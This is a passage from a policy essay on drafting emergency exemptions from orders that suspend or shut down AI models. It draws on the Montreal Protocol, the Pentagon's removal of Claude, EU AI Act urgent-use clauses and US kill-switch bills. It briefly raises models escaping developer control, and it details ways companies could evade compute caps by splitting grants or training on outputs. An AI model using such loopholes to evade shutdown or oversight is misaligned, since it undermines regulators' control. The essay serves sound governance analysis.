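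### The Montreal Protocol's essential-use test

The best template for the wording of that standard may come from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members had to decide which uses could continue after a ban. In 1992 they adopted Decision IV/25, which sets two conditions for calling a use essential and two more for allowing new production to supply it. All four conditions can be adapted to AI.

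| Condition in Decision IV/25 | Version for an AI exemption |
|---|---|
| The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life | Loss of the function would endanger life, health or public safety within a stated number of hours |
| No technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment | No fallback can start in time, carry the load and keep people acceptably safe |
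| Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions | The operator uses the least capable model that will do, for the fewest users, and prevents copying or further training |
| Existing stocks, including recycled material, cannot supply enough of the chemical at sufficient quality | No model or computing power that the rule still permits can do the job |

The first condition needs the most change. "Critical for the functioning of society" works when governments have months to argue about what it covers, but almost any large company could claim it during a suspension. The second condition needs a limit on arguments about cost. A hospital may have to pay a week of overtime to use its fallback, but that expense alone should not make the fallback count as unfeasible.

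Drafters are most likely to forget the fourth condition, which concerns existing stocks. For 1994, the treaty's members allowed no new production of halons, a group of firefighting chemicals, in developed countries, even for essential uses. They reasoned that substitutes existed for most applications and that existing stocks were sufficient. In AI, the equivalent of a stock is the set of models that the order leaves running. If Fable 5 is suspended but an older model that is still running can read the scans well enough, the hospital should use the older model.

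The test also allows an exemption to shrink over time. Asthma inhalers that used CFCs kept their exemption from the ban for years while manufacturers developed other propellants, then lost it country by country as replacements reached patients. Shrinking exemptions this way addresses a problem with any rule that exempts services because they lack a fallback, since a hospital may neglect to build one in order to keep qualifying. Drafters can require operators to submit a dated plan for ending their dependence on the AI system, and bar those who ignore the plan from getting a second exemption.

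The treaty's procedure is far too slow for an emergency. A government nominates a use, a technical panel assesses it, and the members decide at a meeting. That is fast enough for drafting a list or granting a waiver, but in an emergency a duty officer could at most use the four conditions as a checklist. Chemicals are also easier to ration than AI. An official can permit a set number of tonnes of CFCs for inhalers and check the factory's accounts, but the same model and chips can switch quickly from serving a hospital to serving someone else.

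### "No viable alternative" at the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department applied a similar condition to AI. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A memo dated 6 March, described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. It allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". The applicant had to submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan, and only the department's chief information officer could approve it. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down,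 memo says* (2026) adds that exemptions were possible "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

This was a dispute over a supplier's terms rather than a measure against dangerous AI, but it is a rare example of a government writing a narrow exemption from an order to stop using a model. The wording covers the first two conditions of the essential-use test and, with its mitigation plan, part of the third. It sets no time limit within which harm must follow and doesn't define a "viable" alternative. An official who wants Claude removed might consider a slower model viable when the analyst who has to use it would not.

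In March, a unit could have made a strong case for an exemption. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic had until recently provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The Pentagon's leaders seem to have understood this late, and would have learned it earlier from a dependency map. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports an official's account of the moment when they realised how indispensable the company was.

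Six months later the case was much weaker. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven, the data platform through which the military used Claude to analyse intelligence, had moved months before. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it.

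By 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, the company that runs Maven, said the switch had not hampered operations. Palantir is a military contractor and Michael was defending the department's own decision, so neither is a neutral judge of how well the replacements work. Still, the department did replace Claude, which suggests that an official should check again at every renewal whether a function has "no viable alternative".

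The removal also ran past its deadline, which was 2 September by the memo's count. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says nobody has explained it. So it is unclear whether the last systems had exemptions or were late. If they were late, the department in effect gave them an extension that nobody had to justify. A strict test for exemptions does little good if systems can stay in use past the deadline without an exemption.

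The designation is still in force under one of the two laws the department used. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that judges in Washington upheld it two to one on 25 September. A judge in San Francisco had struck down the parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the September decision.

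### Exempting one AI project from a compute limit

Some proposals would exempt an AI project from a compute limit because of who runs it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international institution be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would make cloud companies block everyone else's training runs above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The institution would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet. It would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and move on to stronger models only if it succeeded.

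Supporters want one supervised place for the work because they think competition makes developers careless. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a limit on everyone else would let the consortium study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They also concede that if the consortium found ways to get the same ability from smaller models, a leak of those methods could help others make the largest existing models much more capable.

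A commenter on the forum thread *international treaty for global compute caps* rejects the exemption. They argue that the limit exists because nobody knows how to build systems above it safely, so an AI could escape from an international laboratory as easily as from a company. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is clearly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if it is any higher, crossing it is unsafe for the consortium too. The commenter also thinks people can accept a rule of "zero exceptions" but not "let the more responsible group handle it."

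The objection is strong against the claim that supervision makes training safe, but weaker against the claim that one project is safer than ten. Guards and isolated networks protect a model from thieves, and having no rivals removes a reason to hurry, but neither helps researchers find out whether the model will do what they intend. The two sides disagree most about whether research on controlling advanced AI requires training models above the limit. If researchers can learn enough from smaller models, the exemption is unnecessary. Otherwise, a limit without exceptions may have to last indefinitely, because nobody could gather the evidence needed to lift it.

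*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exemption for a consortium. But it calls for an international agency that would research highly powerful AI and could lift the limit if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The draft does not specify whether the agency may exceed the limit to get that evidence. The agency would also be judging its own research.

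Another option is to raise the limit for everyone, so that no single project gets a privilege. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends keeping a limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the conditions regardless of what the conditions were meant to achieve. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement is about to catch up, and Finke suggests four months' notice.

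Whichever side is right, an emergency exemption is the wrong way to permit such a project. Waiting a month for permission would delay the consortium's research by a month, whereas the stroke patient may lose the ability to speak within the hour. Permanent permission to train above the limit is a standing exclusion, and legislators or treaty members should debate it as one. The case for an exemption would be more urgent if a dangerous AI system were already spreading and defenders wanted a stronger model to fight it. Even then, a new frontier model usually takes weeks or months to train, so the defenders would have to rely on existing models in the first days.

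## Deciding who may authorise an exemption, and whether before or after use

A list of qualifying functions defines what may be exempt, but somebody still has to decide whether there is an emergency, possibly in the middle of the night. A regulator can require approval before use, or let a service start using the system and seek approval within a deadline. In either case, the law can give the decision to an independent body, such as a court.

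### One request under three procedures

Take the night-time hospital again, with its scan-reading model suspended and a suspected stroke patient at the door.

If the rule requires approval before use, the doctor phones the regulator's duty officer, and the model stays off until the officer agrees. The officer can stop a false claim before it does any harm. But the patient loses time while the doctor waits for an answer, and if the office is closed overnight, the hospital has no exemption in practice until it opens.

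If the rule allows use first, the doctor switches the model on and the hospital requests approval within, say, 24 hours. The patient doesn't have to wait, but someone who falsely claims an emergency gets a day's use, or more if the official is slow to decide. This is still stricter than break-glass access, because the permission ends unless the hospital requests approval and an official grants it.

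An independent body matters most when the other candidates have a stake in the decision. The regulator that suspended the model may be reluctant to grant exemptions, since each one suggests that its order was too broad. The hospital's managers are biased towards granting them. A judge has neither bias, but would have to be on call all night and may know little about strokes or AI.

### The EU's urgent-use clauses

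The EU AI Act has two clauses that let an authority act first and seek authorisation afterwards. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police may use the systems for these purposes only in countries whose own law permits it, and they normally need authorisation before each use. In urgent cases, Article 5(3) lets them seek it afterwards.

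Article 46 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. Their providers must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's safety requirements, before anyone uses them. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health or key infrastructure, a national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) can allow a particular system into use for a limited period while the assessment is under way. Article 46(2) lets some public bodies start using a system without that permission.

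| | Article 5(3) | Article 46(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start first | Police and other law-enforcement authorities | Law-enforcement and civil protection authorities |
| When | A duly justified situation of urgency | Urgency for exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety |
| Deadline for the request | Without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest | Without undue delay, during or after the use |
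| Who decides | A court, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding | The market surveillance authority |
| If the answer is no | Stop immediately; discard and delete all data, results and outputs | Stop immediately; discard all results and outputs |

Article 5(3) gives police 24 hours to request authorisation, but neither clause sets a deadline for the decision. Police who file in the twenty-third hour can keep using the system until the court rules. A drafter who copies the clause should add a deadline for the decision and specify what happens if the official misses it.

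The clauses relax the procedure more than the standard. Under Article 5(3), the court must still find, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the period, area and people affected to what is strictly necessary. Under Article 46, the authority may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects to an ordinary authorisation within 15 calendar days, it counts as justified.

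Discarding the outputs makes sense for facial recognition, because a list of identified faces can do harm for as long as it exists, but it works badly in a hospital. By the time an official refuses approval, the doctor has already acted on the scan reading. Deleting it would leave the patient's record incomplete and destroy evidence needed for a later review. But letting an operator keep a model trained during the provisional period would reward a false claim of emergency. An AI exemption should therefore let the operator keep clinical records, but require it to hand any newly trained model and its logs to the reviewer and delete every other copy.

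A hospital could not use either clause to start using a system before authorisation, because both cover only public authorities with policing or civil protection duties. Article 46 also leaves AI in medical devices to the exceptions in medical device law. Neither clause applies when the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model under Article 93, which has no urgent-use provision of its own. The clauses are useful drafting models, but they are exceptions to a ban on surveillance and to a product check, so they are not evidence of how an exemption from a shutdown order would work.

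### US waivers from the agency's own AI officer

At US federal agencies, an exception needs approval before use, and the approver works for the agency that wants it. The Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must safely stop using any system that doesn't comply.

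An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular use. The officer must assess the risks of that system in its setting and determine in writing that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers centrally and report them to the Office of Management and Budget.

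A chief AI officer probably knows the agency's work better than any outsider, and can act without waiting for another institution. But the officer also answers to the managers who want the system to keep running. The second ground for a waiver makes this conflict of interest worse, because "unacceptable" has no fixed meaning and the memorandum doesn't require an estimate of how many hours the agency could manage without the system. When the Pentagon removed Claude, its own chief information officer likewise decided which units could keep it.

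Such waivers are a better template for planned exceptions than for emergencies. They usually lift a safeguard from a system that the agency is otherwise allowed to use, so a mistaken waiver is likely to do less harm than restarting a model that a regulator stopped because it was dangerous. A shutdown regime that used this procedure would need an approver outside the organisation.

### When a service should be allowed to start first

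Whether authorisation should come before or after use depends on the harm from waiting and the harm from false claims. Let p be the probability that a claim is genuine. Let D be the harm that a genuine claimant suffers while waiting for approval, and A the harm that a false claimant does before somebody stops them.

If everyone has to wait, the genuine claimants suffer, and the expected harm is pD for each claim. If everyone may start at once, only the false claims do harm, and the expected harm is (1 − p)A. So the rule should allow use first when

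pD > (1 − p)A.

How strictly to judge a claim is a separate question. The official judges the claim either way, and the formula determines only whether the service runs until the decision. D is therefore smaller than the harm of a final refusal.

The numbers below are invented, and the units don't matter as long as D and A use the same ones.

| p | D | A | Harm if all wait | Harm if all start | Better rule |
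|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 9 | 5 | Use first |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 9 | 20 | Approval first |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 5 | Approval first |

An A of 50 might describe a hospital that wants a familiar model to read brain scans overnight. An A of 200 might describe a customer who wants unrestricted access to a model that can attack computer networks. In both cases, nine in ten claims are genuine. With p and D at these values, the answer changes when A passes 90.

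In the last row, the office is staffed well enough for a duty officer to answer within minutes, which cuts D from 10 to 1. Even the scan-reading hospital should then wait for approval, because waiting would do little harm. A regulator that can't afford a night desk has a stronger reason to allow use before approval.

The formula assumes that the official catches every false claim, but a tired official with only one phone call to go on will miss some. Suppose the official catches only 40% of them. In the second row, making everyone wait would then prevent 0.4 × 20 = 8 units of harm but still cause 9, so use first becomes the better rule even when A is 200. If an official approves nearly everything at night, making genuine claimants wait prevents very little harm. The official could also refuse genuine claims, which is another drawback of requiring approval first.

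For some uses, nobody can reliably estimate A. One example is the harm from restarting a model that may be escaping its developer's control. And if somebody copies a model overnight, refusing approval the next morning will not get it back. Such uses should need approval first however high p is, because the formula averages over harms and would therefore allow a small chance of disaster in exchange for many small savings.

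### How a fast route attracts false claims

The value of p also depends on the procedure, because easier paperwork increases the number of false claims without making emergencies more common. Under a use-first rule, a dishonest applicant gets a day's access even if the official later refuses the exemption, so applying is worthwhile even with a weak story.

If 90 of 100 claims are genuine, D is 10 and A is 50, letting everyone start saves the genuine claimants 900 units of harm, while the ten false claims do 500. Once word spreads and there are more than 18 false claims, they do more harm than is saved. With 30 false claims, p falls to 0.75 and the harm they do rises to 1,500 units. A may rise as well, because the people most willing to lie for access probably want it for something that pays well or that no official would approve.

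A regulator therefore can't rely on the value of p that it measured when everyone had to wait. That value came from applicants who thought a slow and uncertain procedure was worth the trouble. A quick and easy procedure attracts different applicants, as California's blackout list did in 2001.

The regulator can slow the decline, and make forged requests less likely to succeed, by opening the fast route only to services that registered before the suspension. But a registered hospital can still exaggerate, so the regulator should also track the share of claims it refuses after use. In the example, the fast route stops being worthwhile when more than one claim in six is false. The regulator will approve some false claims, so the share it refuses will understate the share that are false. It should therefore close or narrow the route for a function well before refusals reach one in six.

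### Who knows whether a claim is safe to grant

A doctor who can tell that a patient is having a stroke still cannot judge what a suspended model might do. Perez observes that organisations that use AI cannot inspect the models themselves. Regulators are only beginning to build that capacity, so both rely on what the developer tells them, and the developer usually wants its model back in service. Airlines depend less on aircraft manufacturers because they have their own engineers and independent investigators examine accidents.

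In the formula, the hospital knows most about p and D, and the regulator should know most about A. Break-glass access leaves the whole decision to the doctor, while approval by an AI regulator leaves it to somebody who has never seen the patient. A drafter can split the decision between them. When the regulator issues the suspension, it estimates A for each listed function, without the pressure of a particular case, and marks the functions that may start without prior approval. On the night, the doctor decides only whether there is an emergency. The duty officer has to approve the use of any unmarked function before it starts.

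An independent body would then hear the cases in which the regulator has the most at stake, such as a complaint that the regulator left a function off the list or a third request from the same hospital. These cases can usually wait a day or two, which makes it easier to find a panel that includes both a clinician and somebody who understands the model. Article 5(3) could rely on courts because they have long authorised police searches at short notice, but no court has comparable experience of deciding whether a suspended model is safe enough to run.

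### What laws on stopping AI leave out

An exemption has to fit the order it departs from, and few such orders have a complete legal framework. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including technical standards and companies' own policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's law. Only three of the seven can stop a system in operation. The other four act on a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output.

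Even the laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam are incomplete. In the EU, the organisation using a high-risk system and its human overseer have the power to stop it while it is running, and no public authority can do this for them. In South Korea, the head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown, so a hospital seeking an exemption might not know which agency to call. Vietnam's law divides duties most clearly but, like the others, doesn't fully specify what to preserve and when to resume.

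If the law doesn't say when operation may resume, a hospital can use its model only by repeatedly renewing its exemption, and the duty officer ends up deciding by default whether the model is safe. If nobody has to preserve the logs, a reviewer cannot establish what an exempt user did. One of the Chinese measures, which covers chatbots that imitate people, does require providers to store the records when they stop a service over a major security threat.

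Perez proposes that emergency orders identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users. Each order would give reasons, state who can certify that operation may resume, and expire after a short period unless an official showed again that it was necessary. Those affected, who could include a hospital that had lost its model, would get prompt review. The survey left out laws that regulate older activities that now incorporate AI, such as vehicle codes. These laws may contain better procedures for exceptions, so the survey is evidence only about AI legislation, and a hospital's lawyer could have other law to use.

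### The AI Kill Switch Act

American proposals have recognised that a sudden stop can cause harm, but have not given the people harmed a remedy. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which according to Perez covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would have had to set out the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider the disruption it could cause. But a hospital would have had to rely on its supplier to take the duty to consider disruption seriously.

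The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would move much of that judgement to the government. It covers companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would make rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

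When making those rules, the Secretary must consider graduated responses, including slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent operations "to a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The standards could therefore include a fallback for hospitals, but a duty to consider these matters doesn't oblige the Secretary to require one.

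The emergency power is in a separate subsection, which doesn't repeat those considerations. After certain serious incidents, including a loss of control or an unintended act that kills at least ten people, the Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order must therefore be proportionate to what the AI did, but the Secretary doesn't have to weigh how the stop will affect patients. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry and, as far as practicable, tell users about the order and its likely effect on them.

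The bill gives a user who gets that notice no way to act on it. Only the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, within 48 hours, and the order stays in force while the Secretary decides. If the Secretary hasn't answered within five days of the petition, the petition fails. The company then has until 60 days after the order to go to a federal appeals court in Washington. If the company takes the full 48 hours to petition, a week can pass before it gets a refusal, during which the stroke patients at its customer's hospital depend on the fallback.

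The company may not argue very hard for the hospital, because defying an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day. If it is unsure whether the order lets it keep serving hospitals, disconnecting them is safer for the company. The bill would require the company to be able to suspend an account that poses a risk, but it would not require the ability to keep chosen accounts running while stopping all others, which a hospital exemption needs.

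TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern for businesses and suggested a backup system that can switch immediately to another model. This is sound advice for a company that can afford it. A hospital may also need time to test a replacement before using it on brain scans.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise somebody will have to introduce it again, and its drafters could then add an exemption.

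### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

A rival bill would give the government more ways to spare particular users. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, or restrict it for particular people, purposes or means of access. An order could therefore bar the general public from using a model but still allow its use for reading emergency scans.

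| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for an order | A serious incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| When the order ends | No date | Within 45 days if provisional; after 90 days if final, unless renewed on a new finding |
| Conditions for lifting it | None | Each order must state them |
| Who can ask the Secretary to reconsider | The company | The developer |
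| If the Secretary never answers | The petition fails after five days | The provisional order lapses |

The developer can apply to have an order lifted "in whole or in part", and the Secretary has to decide within 14 days. A developer could use this to ask for an exception for hospitals. But a hospital can't apply for itself, and 14 days is too long for a function it can't do without for an hour. The courts would be slower still, because except on constitutional claims, they couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

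An order would also cover some of the substitutes a hospital might have ready. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it covers any version made by modifying the suspended model's weights, so a hospital that had adapted the model to its own scanners would lose that version too. The hospital could keep using a separate, smaller model that it had trained on the suspended model's outputs before the order, because the clause covers models trained on those outputs only if they are built after the order.

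The bill would create licensed independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers' models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. These assessors would know far more about a model than a judge would, so they could advise on exemptions. Their independence would be limited because the developer would hire them, although the bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest.

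The two bills also treat an official's silence differently. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an overloaded Secretary can let petitions fail without reading them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that asks for a hearing on a provisional order must get a decision before the Secretary can issue a final one, so inaction eventually ends the restriction. That puts pressure on the government to act, but it could also lift the restriction on a dangerous model because an office was short of staff. For exemption requests, the formula suggests that a function that should start before approval should keep running until somebody answers, while a request for a function that needs approval first should be treated as denied if nobody answers.

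Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described a planned Senate bill with no timetable for a vote. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Act would provide "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, with due process, and would let states adopt stronger protections. The sponsors have not yet published the bill's text and are asking experts for suggestions.

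A first step could be to let a registered hospital apply in its own name, because its supplier will be busy with other problems during a shutdown. Providers would have to be able to keep registered accounts connected, and the Secretary would have to specify in each order which functions may continue while an official considers a request. In the example of the hospital at night, the doctor could then use the model for the first patient, and the hospital's managers would have until the next day to justify that use.

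## Limiting compute, functions and duration

To be usable, an emergency exemption must limit which model the hospital runs, what it uses the model for, how much compute it uses and how long the permission lasts. If the duty officer says only, "You may keep using your AI until the emergency is over," then, taken literally, the hospital could switch to another model, train a new one on the same machines, or still be relying on the permission next year. There also needs to be a running total of what each user has been granted, because several small exemptions can add up to a large one.

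### Five limits and what each prevents

| Limit | Wording for the hospital at night | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named model and version | Version 4.2 of the scan-reading model, unmodified | Swapping in a newer or retrained model that no regulator has examined |
| Permitted function | Flagging strokes on emergency brain scans when no radiologist is in the building | Using the model for billing, research or other customers |
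| Amount of computing | 10¹⁹ FLOP per grant | Diverting the chips to training |
| Expiry | 72 hours after the grant | A permission that outlasts the emergency |
| Total across renewals and related companies | 10²⁰ FLOP for the whole suspension | Adding small grants together |

Both computing limits are generous. If the hospital reads a hundred brain scans a night and each takes 10¹⁶ FLOP (the numbers are invented), three nights take 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP leaves room for an unusually busy weekend but is far too small to train a capable general-purpose model.

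Naming a version causes problems because suppliers often update their software. If the supplier fixes a security flaw during the suspension, the hospital would have to choose between the version it may lawfully run and the one with the fix. The grant can allow such a fix if the supplier reports it the same day and changes nothing else.

The cumulative limit on exempt computing has to apply to each model as well as each company. Otherwise, one company could train a model for three days under an exemption, then pass the half-trained model to a sister company with its own exemption, and neither would exceed its limit. A rule that adds up all the exempt computing spent on one model, whoever owns the chips, would catch this, even between partners with no common owner.

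### Why running a model is safer than training one

Inference doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. When the exemption ends, a hospital that used it to read scans has the readings and the same model as before. Training produces a new model, which the user can keep. A regulator can assess three more nights of scan reading from the existing model's record, but has no record for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

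Some draft treaties make the same distinction for a more practical reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let people keep using existing models but ban large modifications to them. Developers have already published the weights of many models, so no authority could stop people from running them, but it could feasibly prevent large-scale retraining. Existing models may still be harmful, so the case for exempting inference applies only to a model version that the regulator considers acceptable for the function in question.

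The distinction between inference and training is also unclear, most obviously when a model's outputs become training data. A user could have a suspended model generate millions of worked answers, store them, and train another model on them after the exemption ends. Generating one token (about a short word of text) takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, so with 10²³ FLOP, a model with 100 billion parameters could generate up to 500 billion tokens. The risk depends on what the model produces. The outputs of a scan reader that reports "stroke suspected" or "no stroke suspected" are of very little use for training another model, while those of a general chatbot can be very useful. An exemption for a general model should therefore limit the volume of output too, and forbid anyone to train on it.

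In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the computing may go into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts the whole process as training, though it acknowledges in a note that AlphaGo, the 2016 Go-playing system, does not fit neatly into the division between training and inference.

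Medical software can mix training with inference for legitimate reasons, for example by recalibrating itself to a hospital's scanners. A drafter can cover all these cases by forbidding the user to change any model's weights with the exempt compute or its outputs. The hospital would have to switch recalibration off, which might make the readings slightly less accurate after a few weeks. A regulator also needs a way to check that the chips are only running inference.

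### How ten short grants add up

A grant of 72 hours on 1,000 rented chips may look modest to a duty officer. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 259,200 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP.

Ten consecutive grants last thirty days and total 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP, passing 10²⁴ on the twenty-ninth day. This assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, runs at about 40% of its rated speed, because chips rarely reach their rated speed in real training. The draft treaty rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second.

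How serious this is depends on the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. It lists Miotti's threshold as 10²⁷, but Miotti's 2023 treaty sets 10²⁴, so the higher number probably comes from the later plan *A Narrow Path*. It also lists a ban at 10²⁵ from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), but their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, gives that number as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

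| Proposal | Training limit | Lower thresholds | One grant (10²³) | Ten grants (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10²⁴ | 10²³ for further training of an existing model; reporting from 10²² | Breaks the limit for existing models | Breaks both limits |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | Regulation from 10²¹ | Regulated | Breaks the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | Allowed | Allowed |
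| Highest limits in *How to Catch a GPU* | 10²⁷ | Licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵ | Allowed | Allowed |

*An International Agreement* uses the same numbers as the first row. It sets its main limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Ten grants would amount to about a third of that training run. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the same cluster would need almost eighty years of renewals to exceed it, so a drafter setting that limit should worry more about the size of the cluster than the number of grants.

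The proposals also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, whereas the *If Anyone Builds It* draft uses either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the user's chosen format, whichever is higher. Developers often train in formats of 16 bits or fewer, and those operations might not count under a literal reading of Miotti's definition. An exemption has to specify its unit, and it should also specify whether to count the operations that chips actually perform or the number they could have performed at their rated speed. Using rated speed is stricter and easier to check. By that measure, the 1,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ during the fourth grant.

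A treaty limit on each training run may not stop a company that spreads its training over several grants. A run that is paused and resumed under each new grant is still one run, and eventually breaks the ban. But the company could describe its work as ten separate rounds of further training on an existing model. If each round lasted 69 hours rather than 72, each would stay just under 10²³ FLOP. The draft's definitions do not specify whether the compute used in successive rounds on the same model is counted together.

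A cumulative cap closes that gap. Suppose the exemption allows 5 × 10²² FLOP in total for any one model, half the lowest ban threshold in the table. The cluster would use that up in about 35 hours, partway through the first grant, and renewing the grant wouldn't restore it. The cap wouldn't affect the hospital, whose total is 10²⁰ FLOP. For small users, the regulator could limit the number of chips instead. *An International Agreement* calculates that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. Even ten 72-hour grants at full speed would leave them below 5 × 10²² FLOP.

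The cap is harder to set for a large service. A national ambulance system might need 1,000 chips to run its models, and in a month it would perform 10²⁴ operations without training anything. Such a service needs a higher cap for inference, and must prove that it uses the chips only for that. Any figure will also go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to build a capable model, and suggest that an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly. If an exemption's cap is a fraction of the limit in force, it can change whenever that limit is revised.

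### Methyl bromide and a cap on quantity

The Montreal Protocol sets a fixed limit on emergency use of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored crops but damages the ozone layer. Under Decision IX/7 of 1997, a country facing an emergency needs only to notify the treaty's secretariat, not get approval, before using up to 20 tonnes. The secretariat and a technical panel then evaluate the use against the treaty's criteria for critical uses and report to the next meeting of the members, who can give guidance on future emergencies and reconsider the 20-tonne limit.

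The 20-tonne limit is small enough that a false claim would do little damage to the treaty. The United States used about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, the baseline year, so the limit was less than a thousandth of its consumption. Larger requests had to go through the slower procedure for critical uses. That procedure was lenient at first and allowed the United States more than 9,000 tonnes for 2005, the first year of the full ban in developed countries. But the members made that decision openly, without relying on the emergency exemption, and reduced the amounts over the following years.

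An AI regime could likewise let a registered hospital start at once within a small computing limit, and send anyone who needs more to the waiver office. Two features of the methyl bromide decision need changing. A single limit for everybody is too loose for some, since 20 tonnes could exceed a small country's normal annual use. The decision also limits the amount per emergency but not the number of emergencies, so a running total is needed to limit use across them. A quantity limit works better for inference than for training, because a trained model remains after the computing allowance is spent, whereas methyl bromide is gone once a farmer has released it into the soil.

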